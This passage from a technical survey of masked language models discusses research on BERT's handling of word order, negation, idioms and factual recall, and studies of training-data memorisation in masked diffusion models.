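With one word hidden, the two sets of probabilities were close. An English example shows why. If the visible words are "the", "chef", "chopped" and "onion", the missing word is probably another "the", whatever order they come in. The probabilities differed more when more words were hidden, because the model also has to work out which word belongs in which gap. Removing the position embeddings from BERT-style models likewise made little difference with one hidden word and an increasing difference as more were hidden.

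This may help explain why RoBERTa performed so well after training on shuffled text, since it trained with most of each sentence visible. It also suggests that masked diffusion models, which often train with half or more of the words hidden, would lose more from shuffled pretraining. That prediction still needs testing, because nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment of Sinha and colleagues on a masked diffusion model such as LLaDA, or on a newer encoder such as ModernBERT, and because the artificial language had a strictly fixed word order, which makes position more informative than it is in real text.

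## Do predictions change when the meaning of a sentence changes?

Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the words "chef" and "onion" to see how BERT represents a sentence. A similar change can test what a model predicts. Researchers write a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property they want to test, and compare the probabilities the model gives in each.

"A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Both contain "robin", which is strongly associated with "bird", so a model relying on that association would give much the same answers to both. If the model uses the meaning of "not", "bird" should become less probable in the second sentence relative to words such as "tree". Adding any word might change a prediction, so a careful test also includes a control in which the added word barely changes the meaning, such as "A robin is really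 a ___".

### Scoring a whole sentence

Some minimal pairs have no blank, such as "Dogs chase cats" and "Dogs chases cats". A left-to-right model can score each sentence by adding up the log-probability of every word given the words before it. BERT has no fixed order of prediction, so Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, used the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). They hid each token in turn, left all the others visible, and added up the log-probabilities:

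$$\mathrm{PLL}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i}).$$

With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Hidden word | "Dogs chase cats" | "Dogs chases cats" |
|---|---|---|
| First | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | ln 0.02 = −3.91 |
| Second | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | ln 0.001 = −6.91 |
| Third | ln 0.4 = −0.92 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 |
| PLL | −4.83 | −12.02 |

The grammatical sentence gets the higher score. Much of the difference comes from the verb itself, but the wrong verb also makes "dogs" harder to predict.

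The PLL is not the log-probability of the sentence, because each word helps to predict the others and the sum counts that help more than once. For a text of just two words, $a$ and $b$, and a model with the right probabilities, the excess is

$$\mathrm{PLL}(a,b) - \log p(ab) = \log \frac{p(ab)}{p(a)\,p(b)} = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b).$$

So the PLL of a collocation exceeds its true log-probability by its PMI. With the invented numbers used earlier for "Kuala Lumpur", the true log-probability is −9.3 and the PLL is −0.2. The same effect appears in real models. GPT-2 gives "San Francisco" a log-probability of −8.7, mostly because "San" is hard to predict without context. RoBERTa-large gives it a PLL of −1.0, because "San" is over 99% probable once "Francisco" is visible.

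Salazar and colleagues consider this an advantage for judging fluency, since a rare name is no less fluent than a common one. But it can distort the comparison between two sentences in a minimal pair. "The jewel thief thanked the police" gets a bonus for "jewel thief", which may outweigh the fact that "The jewel dealer thanked the police" makes more sense. The bonus cancels out only when both sentences contain the same collocations.

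Words split into several tokens, such as "souvenir" ("so", "uven" and "ir"), get similarly inflated scores, because the model can guess the hidden piece from the visible ones, as in the "eigenvalue" example. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that this made rare words look far too probable. In their test sentences, where BERT split about a fifth of the words, sentences with more tokens tended to get higher scores, when they should get lower ones.

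Their remedy is to hide the later pieces of a word along with the piece being predicted. For "souvenir", the model predicts "so" with the whole word hidden, then "uven" with only "so" visible, then "ir" with both earlier pieces visible. Hiding the whole word for every piece worked less well because it penalised rare words too heavily.

### Grammar is the easy part

Researchers use these scores on *BLiMP* (2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 grammatical minimal pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. Linguists wrote templates, a program filled them with words, and people checked the results. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score, so guessing would get 50% right.

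| Model | Original PLL | PLL with later word pieces also hidden |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| BERT-large | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.5% | 87.5% |

People score 88.6%, and a GPT-2 model about the size of BERT-large scores 82.6%. The masked models have an advantage because they use the words on both sides of the masked word. In "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs", BERT correctly scored "have" above "has". GPT-2 scored "has" higher, probably because the singular "Winston Churchill" comes just before the verb.

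That sentence also illustrates a criticism in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) that the templates produce repetitive structures and often implausible meanings. The repetition makes the test narrower than one would expect from 67,000 pairs. The implausible meanings may help, because a model can't have seen many sentences about pamphlets resembling photographs and has to rely less on familiar phrases. Differences in sentence length can also skew the scores, so *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses only pairs with equal numbers of tokens.

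On BLiMP, BERT-large scores 91.9% on subject-verb agreement, about the same as people (90.9%). On quantifiers, words such as "every" and "few", it scores 72.8%, well below people (86.6%). But most of BLiMP tests whether a sentence is well formed, and a model could do well on that without tracking what the sentence means.

### Who served whom

Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, tested meaning more directly with materials from experiments on people. One set contains 44 pairs of sentences, with two nouns swapped between the sentences in each pair. In one pair, a restaurant owner forgot "which customer the waitress had ___" in the first sentence and "which waitress the customer had ___" in the second.

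"What BERT Is Not" (Ettinger, 2020) tested BERT on pairs of sentences that use the same words but swap who does what to whom. For example, "served" fits "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___" but is odd in "the restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had ___". BERT-base gave such verbs a higher probability in the sentence they fit 75.0% of the time, and BERT-large did so 86.4% of the time. A model that used only co-occurrence would give the verb the same probability in both sentences, so these results show that BERT uses word order when it fills in blanks.

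The differences were often small. When Ettinger counted only differences of more than 0.01, the scores fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. Among people, the share who supplied the verb differed by 0.233 on average between the two versions. But when a sentence has many possible endings, an absolute threshold can miss large relative changes, such as a fiftyfold rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.005.

The two models also seem to fill the blank differently. For "which girl the bear had ___", both suggested verbs such as "attacked" and "killed". When the girl and the bear changed places, BERT-base still suggested "killed" and "bitten", while BERT-large suggested words like "found" and "chosen" instead. Ettinger then replaced one of the nouns with a vague word such as "one". When the replaced noun was the object, the rate at which BERT-large had the expected verb among its top five suggestions fell from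 37.5% to 18.2%. For BERT-base, the rate hardly changed, falling from 27.3% to 26.1%. The smaller model, BERT-base, evidently relied more on one noun and its associations.

Such comparisons are rough because they use only 44 pairs. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) used GPT-3 to write more and filtered them by hand, producing 750 pairs. On the larger set, BERT-large had the expected verb among its top five predictions 21.5% of the time, and RoBERTa-large's rate fell to 26.1%, from 55.7% on the smaller set. The best-performing model also changed.

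Part of that drop probably comes from new blanks that more words could reasonably fill. When two people filled in a sample of them, they gave the expected verb only 10% of the time and rarely agreed with each other. The larger set doesn't repeat Ettinger's comparison between the right and reversed sentences, so it doesn't change the evidence for word order. But it does give reason to put less trust in a ranking of models based on 44 pairs.

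### "A robin is not a ___"

Ettinger's best-known result concerns negation. She used 18 nouns and their categories to write 72 simple true or false statements, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree".

In the affirmative sentences, both BERT models gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one every time. In the negative sentences, they never did. BERT-large's top two words for "A robin is a ___" were "bird" and "robin", and for "A robin is not a ___" they were "robin" and "bird". (A measure of electrical activity in people's brains shows a similar insensitivity within half a second of reading, although people readily say which sentences are true.)

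Ettinger also tested sentences that people are more likely to say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". BERT-large gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in all of the natural negative sentences, but in none of the negative sentences designed to sound less natural. Each group seems to have had only about eight sentences. She suggests that the natural sentences resemble ones that were common in BERT's training data. If so, BERT-large succeeded because the phrasing was familiar.

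Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested negation on a much larger scale, inserting words such as "not" into factual prompts from an existing collection to make 42,867 negated sentences. They tested base and large versions of BERT and three models of other types. They also tried misprimes, which are misleading words placed before the prompt. The table shows BERT-large's top answers.

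| Prompt | Original | Negated | With a misprime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds can ___. | fly | fly | talk (after "Talk?") |
| A beagle is a type of ___. | dog | dog | dog (after "Pigeon?") |
| Lexus is owned by ___. | Toyota | Ferrari | Microsoft (after "Microsoft?") |

"Fly" was slightly more probable after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can". In the largest group, with about 20,000 facts, BERT-large gave the same top answer to the original and negated sentences 45% of the time. Its top answer changed in the other cases, so it did not ignore the negation entirely. But a changed answer isn't necessarily correct, and the overall ranking of possible answers stayed very similar.

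Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT does badly because negative sentences are rare in its training text, but their own experiment casts doubt on whether this fully explains it. They trained a new BERT on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences about 200 invented subjects. Each subject belonged to a group, which determined which of ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad", applied. For some subjects, the corpus contained only positive or only negative sentences, and the model had to infer the missing ones.

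The network learned about 90% of the sentences in its training data but got only about 20% of the new ones right. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled "true" or "false", it classified every new sentence correctly. So the network could learn the rule, but it didn't learn it from masked prediction on this corpus.

### Were these fair tests of negation?

A model with perfectly accurate probabilities might fail Ettinger's test. Writers usually deny things that a reader might otherwise believe, so "A whale is not a fish" is a much more likely sentence than "A whale is not a tree", although both are true. For the same reason, "bird" could well be more likely than "tree" after "A robin is not a", even though it makes the sentence false. If "not" reduced the ratio between their probabilities from 10,000 to 10, that would be a large response to the change in meaning, but the model would still fail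 because "bird" remained more probable than "tree".

Shivagunde and colleagues also rebuilt the negation test, with 770 pairs from templates and 750 from GPT-3. BERT-large had the right category among its top five predictions for every affirmative sentence in the small original test, but for only 65.1% and 53.8% of those in the new sets. Its knowledge of categories was therefore less reliable than the original results suggested. But adding "not" changed its top answer more often, in 53.5% and 40.3% of the new pairs compared with 33.3% of the original pairs. They conclude that the small test may have made BERT look less sensitive to negation than it is.

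But their measure counts any change of answer as sensitivity, even a change from "bird" to "robin" after "A robin is not a", which replaces one false statement with another. The larger sets therefore don't overturn Ettinger's finding that BERT ranked the false word above the true one in all 18 sentences. That result is unlikely to be a fluke, even in such a small test, though all the sentences followed the same pattern.

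In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) objected that test sentences such as "Birds cannot fly" can be true in some settings. Someone looking at ostriches might say it, meaning those birds. People judge the sentence false because they assume a setting such as a biology lesson, and there is no particular reason to expect a model to do the same. They therefore put the necessary information into the prompt, as in "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___", where "draw" is wrong whatever the model has learned about architects.

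Nearly all the models repeated the verb less often when the first sentence was negative. The best model, a version of RoBERTa-large with extra training on 315,000 selected Wikipedia sentences, repeated it in 8% of negative cases and 52% of positive ones. When the second sentence was about someone else, who might like drawing, RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time.

The positive and negative prompts differed in more than the negation. The positive ones said that Jessica "tries to draw as often as possible", and often added words such as "so" and "really". Kletz, Amsili and Candito repeated part of the experiment in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) and found that these details had a large effect on the results. With "really does like to" in the second sentence, BERT-large repeated the verb in 100% of positive cases and 96.3% of negative ones.

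They therefore designed a stricter test. Its basic form is "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." For each model, they kept only names, jobs and verbs for which the model filled this blank by repeating the verb, then changed one or both sentences. The table shows how often the model stopped repeating the verb.

| Changed version | Is the verb still acceptable? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
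|---|---|---|---|---|
| ...likes to smoke. She isn't happy to ___. | no | 3.6% | 44.7% | 64.7% |
| ...doesn't like to smoke. She is happy to ___. | no | 1.2% | 16.5% | 82.8% |
| ...doesn't like to smoke. She isn't happy to ___. | yes | 1.5% | 9.7% | 43.5% |
| ...likes to smoke. She is very happy to ___. | yes | 25.5% | 42.9% | 26.0% |

BERT-base hardly reacted to negation. BERT-large seems to react to "isn't", but "very" had almost the same effect, so the result is weak evidence that the model responds to negation. RoBERTa-large reacted to both single negatives far more than to "very", but it still gave the forbidden verb in 17% to 35% of cases.

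RoBERTa-large might have learned a cruder rule, such as avoiding a repeated verb whenever "not" is nearby. The 43.5% in the third row suggests that something like this plays a part, but another control shows that it can't be the whole explanation. Kletz and colleagues used names instead of pronouns to make clear whether the second sentence was about the same person. After "Judith is a diplomat who doesn't like to drink", the model dropped the verb 64.1% of the time when the second sentence was about what Judith likes, but only 1.9% of the time when it was about a different woman. The "not" was there in both cases, so the model's predictions must have depended on whom it applied to.

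Gubelmann and Handschuh's objection therefore changes the conclusion for RoBERTa-large but not for BERT. RoBERTa-large's results show that masked prediction can teach a model something about negation without labels. RoBERTa-large may have learned this partly because it trained on about 160 gigabytes of text, compared with about 17 for BERT. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data.

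### Distracting words

Misprimes test whether a model still gives the right answer when a plausible wrong one appears nearby. Kassner and Schütze used only prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. In the largest group of prompts, adding an unrelated word at the start reduced accuracy by 22 points. Adding a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly reduced it by 60 points, or by 41 when twenty short, neutral sentences separated that answer from the prompt. On prompts about people's birthplaces, adding the highly ranked wrong answer made BERT get almost every one wrong.

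This is strong evidence that BERT often copies a plausible word from its input. Copying isn't always a mistake, since a word that has just appeared in a text is more likely to appear again. "Talk? Birds can ___" also reads a little like a question and its answer, and Kassner and Schütze don't report how people responded to their prompts. The birthplace results are harder to justify. BERT-large changed its answer from Moscow, which was correct, to Kiev after seeing "Kiev?", which is no evidence that the man was born there.

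Gubelmann and Handschuh tried more natural distractions, such as "Many people, but not Jessica, like to draw." Their retrained RoBERTa-large gave the forbidden verb in at most 12% of these cases. An irrelevant sentence about the weather raised the figure to 30%, although it contained no word that would prompt the verb. Distance from the original negation may have mattered more than the distraction itself.

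### When a phrase doesn't mean what its words mean

Idioms distinguish recall of a stored phrase from understanding of its literal meaning. The literal meaning of "crying over spilt ___" allows "wine", "water" or "juice", and only someone who knows the saying would insist on "milk".

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, collected 814 English idioms and removed the last word of each. They had excluded idioms of fewer than four words, because a prompt such as "break a ___" has too many sensible endings. They had also excluded idioms that most of four language models could complete from a fragment, and idioms whose last word resembled an earlier one in meaning, such as "boys will be boys". These filters make it likely that a correct answer comes from memory of the whole phrase.

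BERT-base completed 28.3% of the idioms, BERT-large 37.5% and GPT-2 Large 48.2%. So BERT has stored a fair number of fixed phrases, but it can't complete many others. Its recall depends on more than links between neighbouring words, because the filters removed idioms that could be completed from a few words.

Recall happened in two stages. The right word first rose to the top of the ranking with a low probability, which then increased sharply in the later layers, to over 0.6 on average. For ordinary Wikipedia text, the final probability was only about 0.2.

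These tests don't show whether a model can predict something other than a memorised phrase when the context calls for the literal meaning. Testing that would take a minimal pair, such as one text about a man upset over a minor setback and another about a man weeping beside a broken wine bottle, both ending in "he was crying over spilt ___". A model that used the context should give "wine" a higher probability in the second. Haviv and colleagues deliberately chose idioms whose endings don't normally depend on context, so their results measure only how strongly the phrase is memorised.

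### Newer models

The models that failed on negation date from 2018 and 2019. It is unclear how ModernBERT or LLaDA would do on the same tests, and their larger training sets and different masking rates are not enough to predict the results. A masked diffusion model's training loss gives a bound on the log-likelihood of a whole text, so researchers could score sentences with that bound instead of PLL and avoid PLL's built-in bias towards collocations.

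*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reviews evidence that models don't fully learn negation in standard pretraining, and that negation makes language tasks harder for both BERT-style encoders and large language models. Over 28% of sentences in books contain a negation, so models are trained on plenty of examples, but probably few in which "not" is the only clue to the right word.

Next Sentence Polarity Prediction, a remedy from 2025, adds a training task in which encoders predict whether the next sentence will contain a negation. The 2026 work also uses negative prefixes and suffixes, as in "unhappy", and phrases of several words. Single words such as "not", the focus of most earlier work, generally brought the smallest gains.

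A model may also give a wrong answer even when some of its components process the sentence correctly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which often answered questions with negation incorrectly, although some of their internal components handled it properly. For "not gas", a model could build a representation that made liquids and solids more probable. Attention in the later layers then favoured a simpler shortcut, and switching off the parts responsible greatly improved the answers. BERT may work differently, but the result suggests that a model that fails a minimal pair may still represent the difference.

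## How can recalled text be told apart from inferred knowledge?

A correct answer can be hard to interpret because a model can reach it in several ways. A model that completes "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence" may have read that sentence many times in training, may have inferred the answer from other facts about Dante, or may produce "Florence" for any medieval Italian. To tell these apart, researchers either vary the question or control which facts the model reads in training.

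### Facts as blanks

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built a test called LAMA from blanks like this one. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. A handwritten template for each relation turns the fact into a sentence without its object, and the model ranks about 21,000 candidate words. The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations. (Kassner and Schütze later added "not" to LAMA's prompts for their negation test.)

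BERT-large, without fine-tuning, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of these facts. A conventional system that extracted the facts from Wikipedia sentences stating them, with extra help in matching names, scored 33.8%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%, only about ten points below BERT.

Accuracy on some relations was far from the average. On relations that pair each subject with a single object, such as "capital of", BERT-large scored 74.5%, while always giving the most common answer would score 1.8%, so the model had clearly linked particular countries with particular cities. On a separate set of birth dates, it got 1.4% right.

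Accuracy also rose with how often the object appeared in the training text, but not with how often the subject did. This is odd if BERT recalls facts about the subject, because it should then be more accurate about people who appear more often. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which subjects and objects occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts.

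### Names that reveal the answer

Some LAMA questions, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___", contain their own answers. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) removed the 12% of questions whose answer appears in the subject's name.

A person's name can also be a clue to the answer, though a subtler one. BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, who were also French-speaking actors. Poerner and colleagues therefore prompted BERT for the language, city or country in which each part of a person's name is common. They removed a LAMA question if its right answer was among BERT's top three guesses.

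| Model | All questions | Answer not in the name | No helpful names at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT-large | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| BERT-base, with a vector in place of each name | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

The last row is a control in which Poerner and colleagues replaced each subject's name with a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia's text and links, so the model couldn't see how the name was spelled. Its score hardly changed on the remaining questions, which suggests that they weren't harder in general and that BERT had been relying on the names.

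The filters may remove too much, since a model could know both that Marais spoke French and that Jean is a French name. The 20.2% is therefore a cautious estimate of what BERT-base knows. Plenty of correct answers still remain that the spelling of a name doesn't easily explain.

### Prompts that favour certain answers

The rest of the prompt can also suggest an answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built WIKI-UNI, a test that uses the same 41 relations as LAMA but makes every answer to a relation equally common. The five most common answers to each relation cover 48% of the questions in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI.

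The distribution of BERT-large's answers changed little in response. Its five most frequent predictions for each relation covered 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, leaving prompts such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions for the final blank had a correlation above 0.6 with those it made when the subject was visible. The phrase "was born in" alone made certain cities likely.

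This also explains some of the success of methods that search for better prompts. When the question was where someone worked, the template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second template is about birthplace, but the cities BERT tends to predict with it match LAMA's answers more closely. Putting a solved example before the question, such as Obama's birthplace, mostly helped BERT choose the right type of answer, but didn't help it pick the right city from among other cities.

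Cao and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that earlier scores mainly measured how well the prompts fitted the answers in the dataset. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% on LAMA but only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, and BERT beats that strategy by more on WIKI-UNI (about 15 points) than on LAMA (about 8). BERT must therefore have used the subject in many cases, although WIKI-UNI doesn't show how often it relied only on where the name seemed to come from. Part of the drop in BERT's score from LAMA to WIKI-UNI could also come from rarer answers, which BERT had fewer chances to learn.

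### Which words does the prediction depend on?

LAMA's short prompts leave few words to examine. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, instead used the Wikipedia sentences that the models had trained on. One example says that Columbus, born in 1451, "died 20 May 1506" and was an Italian explorer. The researchers hid the date of death, recorded the model's prediction, then hid two more words and measured how much worse the prediction became.

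They chose the extra words in four ways: words that together determine the date ("Columbus" and "died"), the words closest to it ("died" and "was"), the words with the highest PMI with it ("Columbus" and "explorer"), and random words. Each prediction scores 1 if the right answer ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if it ranks below hundredth. The table shows how far the average score fell.

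| Extra words hidden | BERT-large | SpanBERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that determine the fact | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.136 |
| Closest words | 0.411 | 0.368 | 0.396 |
| Words with the highest PMI | 0.179 | 0.238 | 0.216 |
| Random words | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.099 |

Hiding the closest words harmed predictions by far the most, and hiding the words that determine the fact harmed them only slightly more than hiding random words. SpanBERT, which was trained to fill in runs of hidden words, showed the same pattern.

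Some of this was bound to happen, because the closest words tell the model what sort of thing belongs in the blank. Without "died", even someone who knows the date Columbus died might not realise that it belongs there. The groups also overlap, since "died" is both close to the date and part of the fact.

A second result avoids much of this difficulty. Li and colleagues took facts that a model had restored perfectly in Wikipedia sentences and tested the model on the same facts using several templates. The model did better on facts where its original prediction had depended more on the words that determine the answer, and worse where it had depended more on the words closest to the blank. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a fact tied to the local wording of one sentence is hard to retrieve with different wording.

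### The same fact in different words

A model that knows a fact should give the same answer however someone phrases the question. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tests this with 328 templates for 38 relations. For instance, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should both give the television channel Showtime. People who checked a sample agreed 95.5% of the time that the templates were paraphrases.

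Elazar and colleagues measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one answer. They let the model choose only from the possible answers to each relation, which makes the task easier than LAMA. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) mentions, in its overview of LAMA research, a suggestion that models succeed with such short lists partly by picking the candidate most similar to the subject.

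| Model | Right with the original template | Same answer to two templates | Right with every template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 48.7% | 60.9% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| Most common answer every time | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

A program that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, as the last row shows, so consistency alone proves nothing. RoBERTa-large did slightly worse than that program in the last column, which is a demanding test. Whole-word masking made almost no difference to BERT.

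BERT-large got 65.7% of the facts right with at least one template, more than twice the share it got right with every template. Some of those successes were probably lucky, since each relation had almost nine templates on average. Still, BERT seems able to produce many facts in one wording but not in another.

Pretraining on more text appears to make models more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) found this in RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million to 30 billion tokens. The models were fine-tuned on reasoning tasks, so the result may not carry over to recalling facts.

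Passing a paraphrase test doesn't prove that a model inferred the answer. Wikipedia and the rest of the web probably contain both "Homeland premiered on Showtime" and "Homeland originally aired on Showtime", and the model could have memorised the two sentences separately.

### Training on invented facts

Writing a model's training text is the surest way to know what it contains. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained BERT from scratch on facts about invented things, with meaningless symbols for the names and relations. They built each corpus around one logical rule and withheld 10% of the facts that the rule implied. BERT could complete a withheld fact only by applying the rule to facts in its training text. The examples below translate the symbols into English.

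| Rule | Stated in training | Withheld | Withheld facts completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Birds can fly. | Birds are able to fly. | 98.3% |
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle. | Michelle married Barack. | 98.4% |
| Inverse | John loves soccer. | Soccer thrills John. | 87.2% |
| Implication | Dogs are mammals. | Dogs have hair. | 80.5% |
| Negated opposite | Jupiter is big. | Jupiter is not small. | 20.5% |
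| Two steps | Leopards are faster than sheep. Sheep are faster than snails. | Leopards are faster than snails. | 0.01% |

BERT completed almost 100% of the stated facts under every rule, so a test that mixed stated and withheld facts would have missed these differences. The first four rows show that masked prediction can teach a model to produce facts it has never read. The relevant facts weren't in the prompt, so BERT had to use what it had stored in its parameters.

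The success with symmetry is less impressive because half the relations in that corpus were not symmetric, and BERT reversed those too, close to 100% of the time. It had apparently learned that the two names can always be swapped. The corpus had contained no evidence against this, so Kassner and colleagues added 250 relations that clearly weren't symmetric. BERT still treated them as symmetric in 85% of the new test cases.

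BERT also had some success with two-step inference. When Kassner and colleagues sorted the invented things into groups of ten whose members behaved alike, BERT correctly completed up to 76% of the withheld facts. Perhaps it only had to learn how the groups related to each other, which is much easier than connecting thousands of separate pairs.

They then looked for the same rules in BERT and RoBERTa models trained on ordinary text. For "shares borders with", 152 predictions were symmetric and only 2 were not. For comparisons of countries by size, 54 were consistent and 99 were not. One model predicted both that Brazil is smaller than Russia and that Russia is smaller than Brazil.

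Encyclopaedia articles usually list a country's neighbours but seldom list all the countries smaller than it. The models were therefore consistent on facts that the text had probably stated both ways, and inconsistent on facts they would have had to infer. That looks more like memory than inference, although nobody can be certain without checking the training text. The invented corpora avoid this problem, but each contains a single rule and far less variety than real language.

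### Restoring training text exactly

The same fact can appear in many different sentences, whereas verbatim memorisation concerns one particular text. To test for this memorisation, Luo and colleagues require a model to restore every hidden token within a set number of tries, wherever the tokens are in the text.

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, used a looser measure, the proportion of hidden training tokens that the model ranks first. They trained masked models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, hiding 15% at a time. Larger models needed fewer passes through the text to predict 70% or more of the hidden tokens correctly. Small models learned faster at first, so they often reached thresholds of 60% and below sooner. On a corpus of 39 billion tokens, larger models reached every tested threshold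 in fewer training steps.

This measure of memorisation is accuracy on the training text, so it counts "Lumpur" after "Kuala" as memorised even if the model learned the name elsewhere. A model that restores 90% of the tokens in a corpus must be relying on memory a good deal, since much of what people write isn't that predictable. If it restores only 40%, the score may mostly reflect general skill at filling blanks.

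Average loss can mislead too. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) planted random codes in the training data of a left-to-right model, then trained it further on unrelated data. In one case, the average loss over the first 20 tokens barely changed, but exact recall of the codes fell from 100% to 88% because the further training had damaged recall of a later token. In another, the average loss rose while recall stayed perfect, because nearly all of the rise came from the ordinary words before the code. Tests of memorisation therefore need to focus on the part of the text that the model couldn't have guessed.

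### Memorisation in masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model can fill all its blanks at once or a few at a time, and this affects how often it restores a text exactly. Suppose the model must restore a hidden two-token code and gives the right token a probability of 0.1 in each position. If it fills both positions together, it restores the code with a probability of $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. If it fills one first, and seeing that token raises the probability of the other to 0.9, the probability of restoring the code is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The number of tries needed for an even chance of restoring the code at least once then falls from 69 to 8.

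Luo and colleagues proved that when tokens are filled in a fixed order, splitting the steps more finely never lowers the probability of recovering the text exactly. The proof assumes that seeing more of the correct text never makes the remaining tokens harder to restore. In their experiments with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, exact recovery became more likely as they increased the number of steps.

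Luo and colleagues also trained a left-to-right model of the same size, using the same data and amount of computation. They then trained both models and LLaDA on one pass through a collection of company emails. For 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers from that collection, they counted how many each model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing within 10,000 tries when given the preceding text.

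| Model | Steps | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters | one | 0 | 0 |
| Masked diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters | one per token | 16 | 0 |
| Left-to-right, 1.1 billion parameters | one per token | 213 | 5 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | one | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | one per token | 179 | 23 |

The left-to-right model leaked about 13 times as many addresses as the matched diffusion model. LLaDA leaked slightly fewer addresses than the small left-to-right model, although it was trained on about 150 times as many tokens. The criterion for a leak is generous, since the model needs only an even chance of producing the address within 10,000 tries, or a success rate of about one in 14,000 per try.

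Luo and colleagues suggest that random masking interferes with learning long unbroken passages. They also point out that continuing a text from its beginning is exactly what left-to-right models are trained to do. A test that also showed the text after the address might therefore reveal more memorisation in the diffusion models. The phone numbers are better evidence of memory than the addresses, because a company address may follow a pattern based on the person's name. However, there were too few phone numbers for a firm comparison between the two small models.

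As a check, Luo and colleagues compared the training emails with spam emails that the models hadn't seen. The diffusion model gave the training emails higher probabilities, but company emails and spam differ in style, which could explain some of the gap. Unseen emails from the same company would make a better comparison.

The amount of training data also matters. In *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory*, Elgorni and Lucibello (2026) trained masked diffusion models on small images, treating each colour value as a token. Models trained on small sets could closely restore a training image with 95% of its tokens hidden. Even with every token hidden, they sometimes produced near copies of training images, and did so more often as the training set shrank.

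Elgorni and Lucibello also analysed a one-layer model trained on random sequences of two symbols. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model that restores their hidden symbols better than chance must be using memory. Better-than-chance predictions on text do not prove memorisation, because almost any sentence is partly predictable.

### Leaving a text out of training

Counterfactual memorisation deals with predictability directly, by comparing models that trained on a text with models that didn't. In the definition from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on a set of texts $S$, and $M$ measures its performance on a text $x$, such as the proportion of tokens it predicts correctly. Then

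$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S:\,x \in S}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S:\,x \notin S}\big[M(A(S), x)\big].$$

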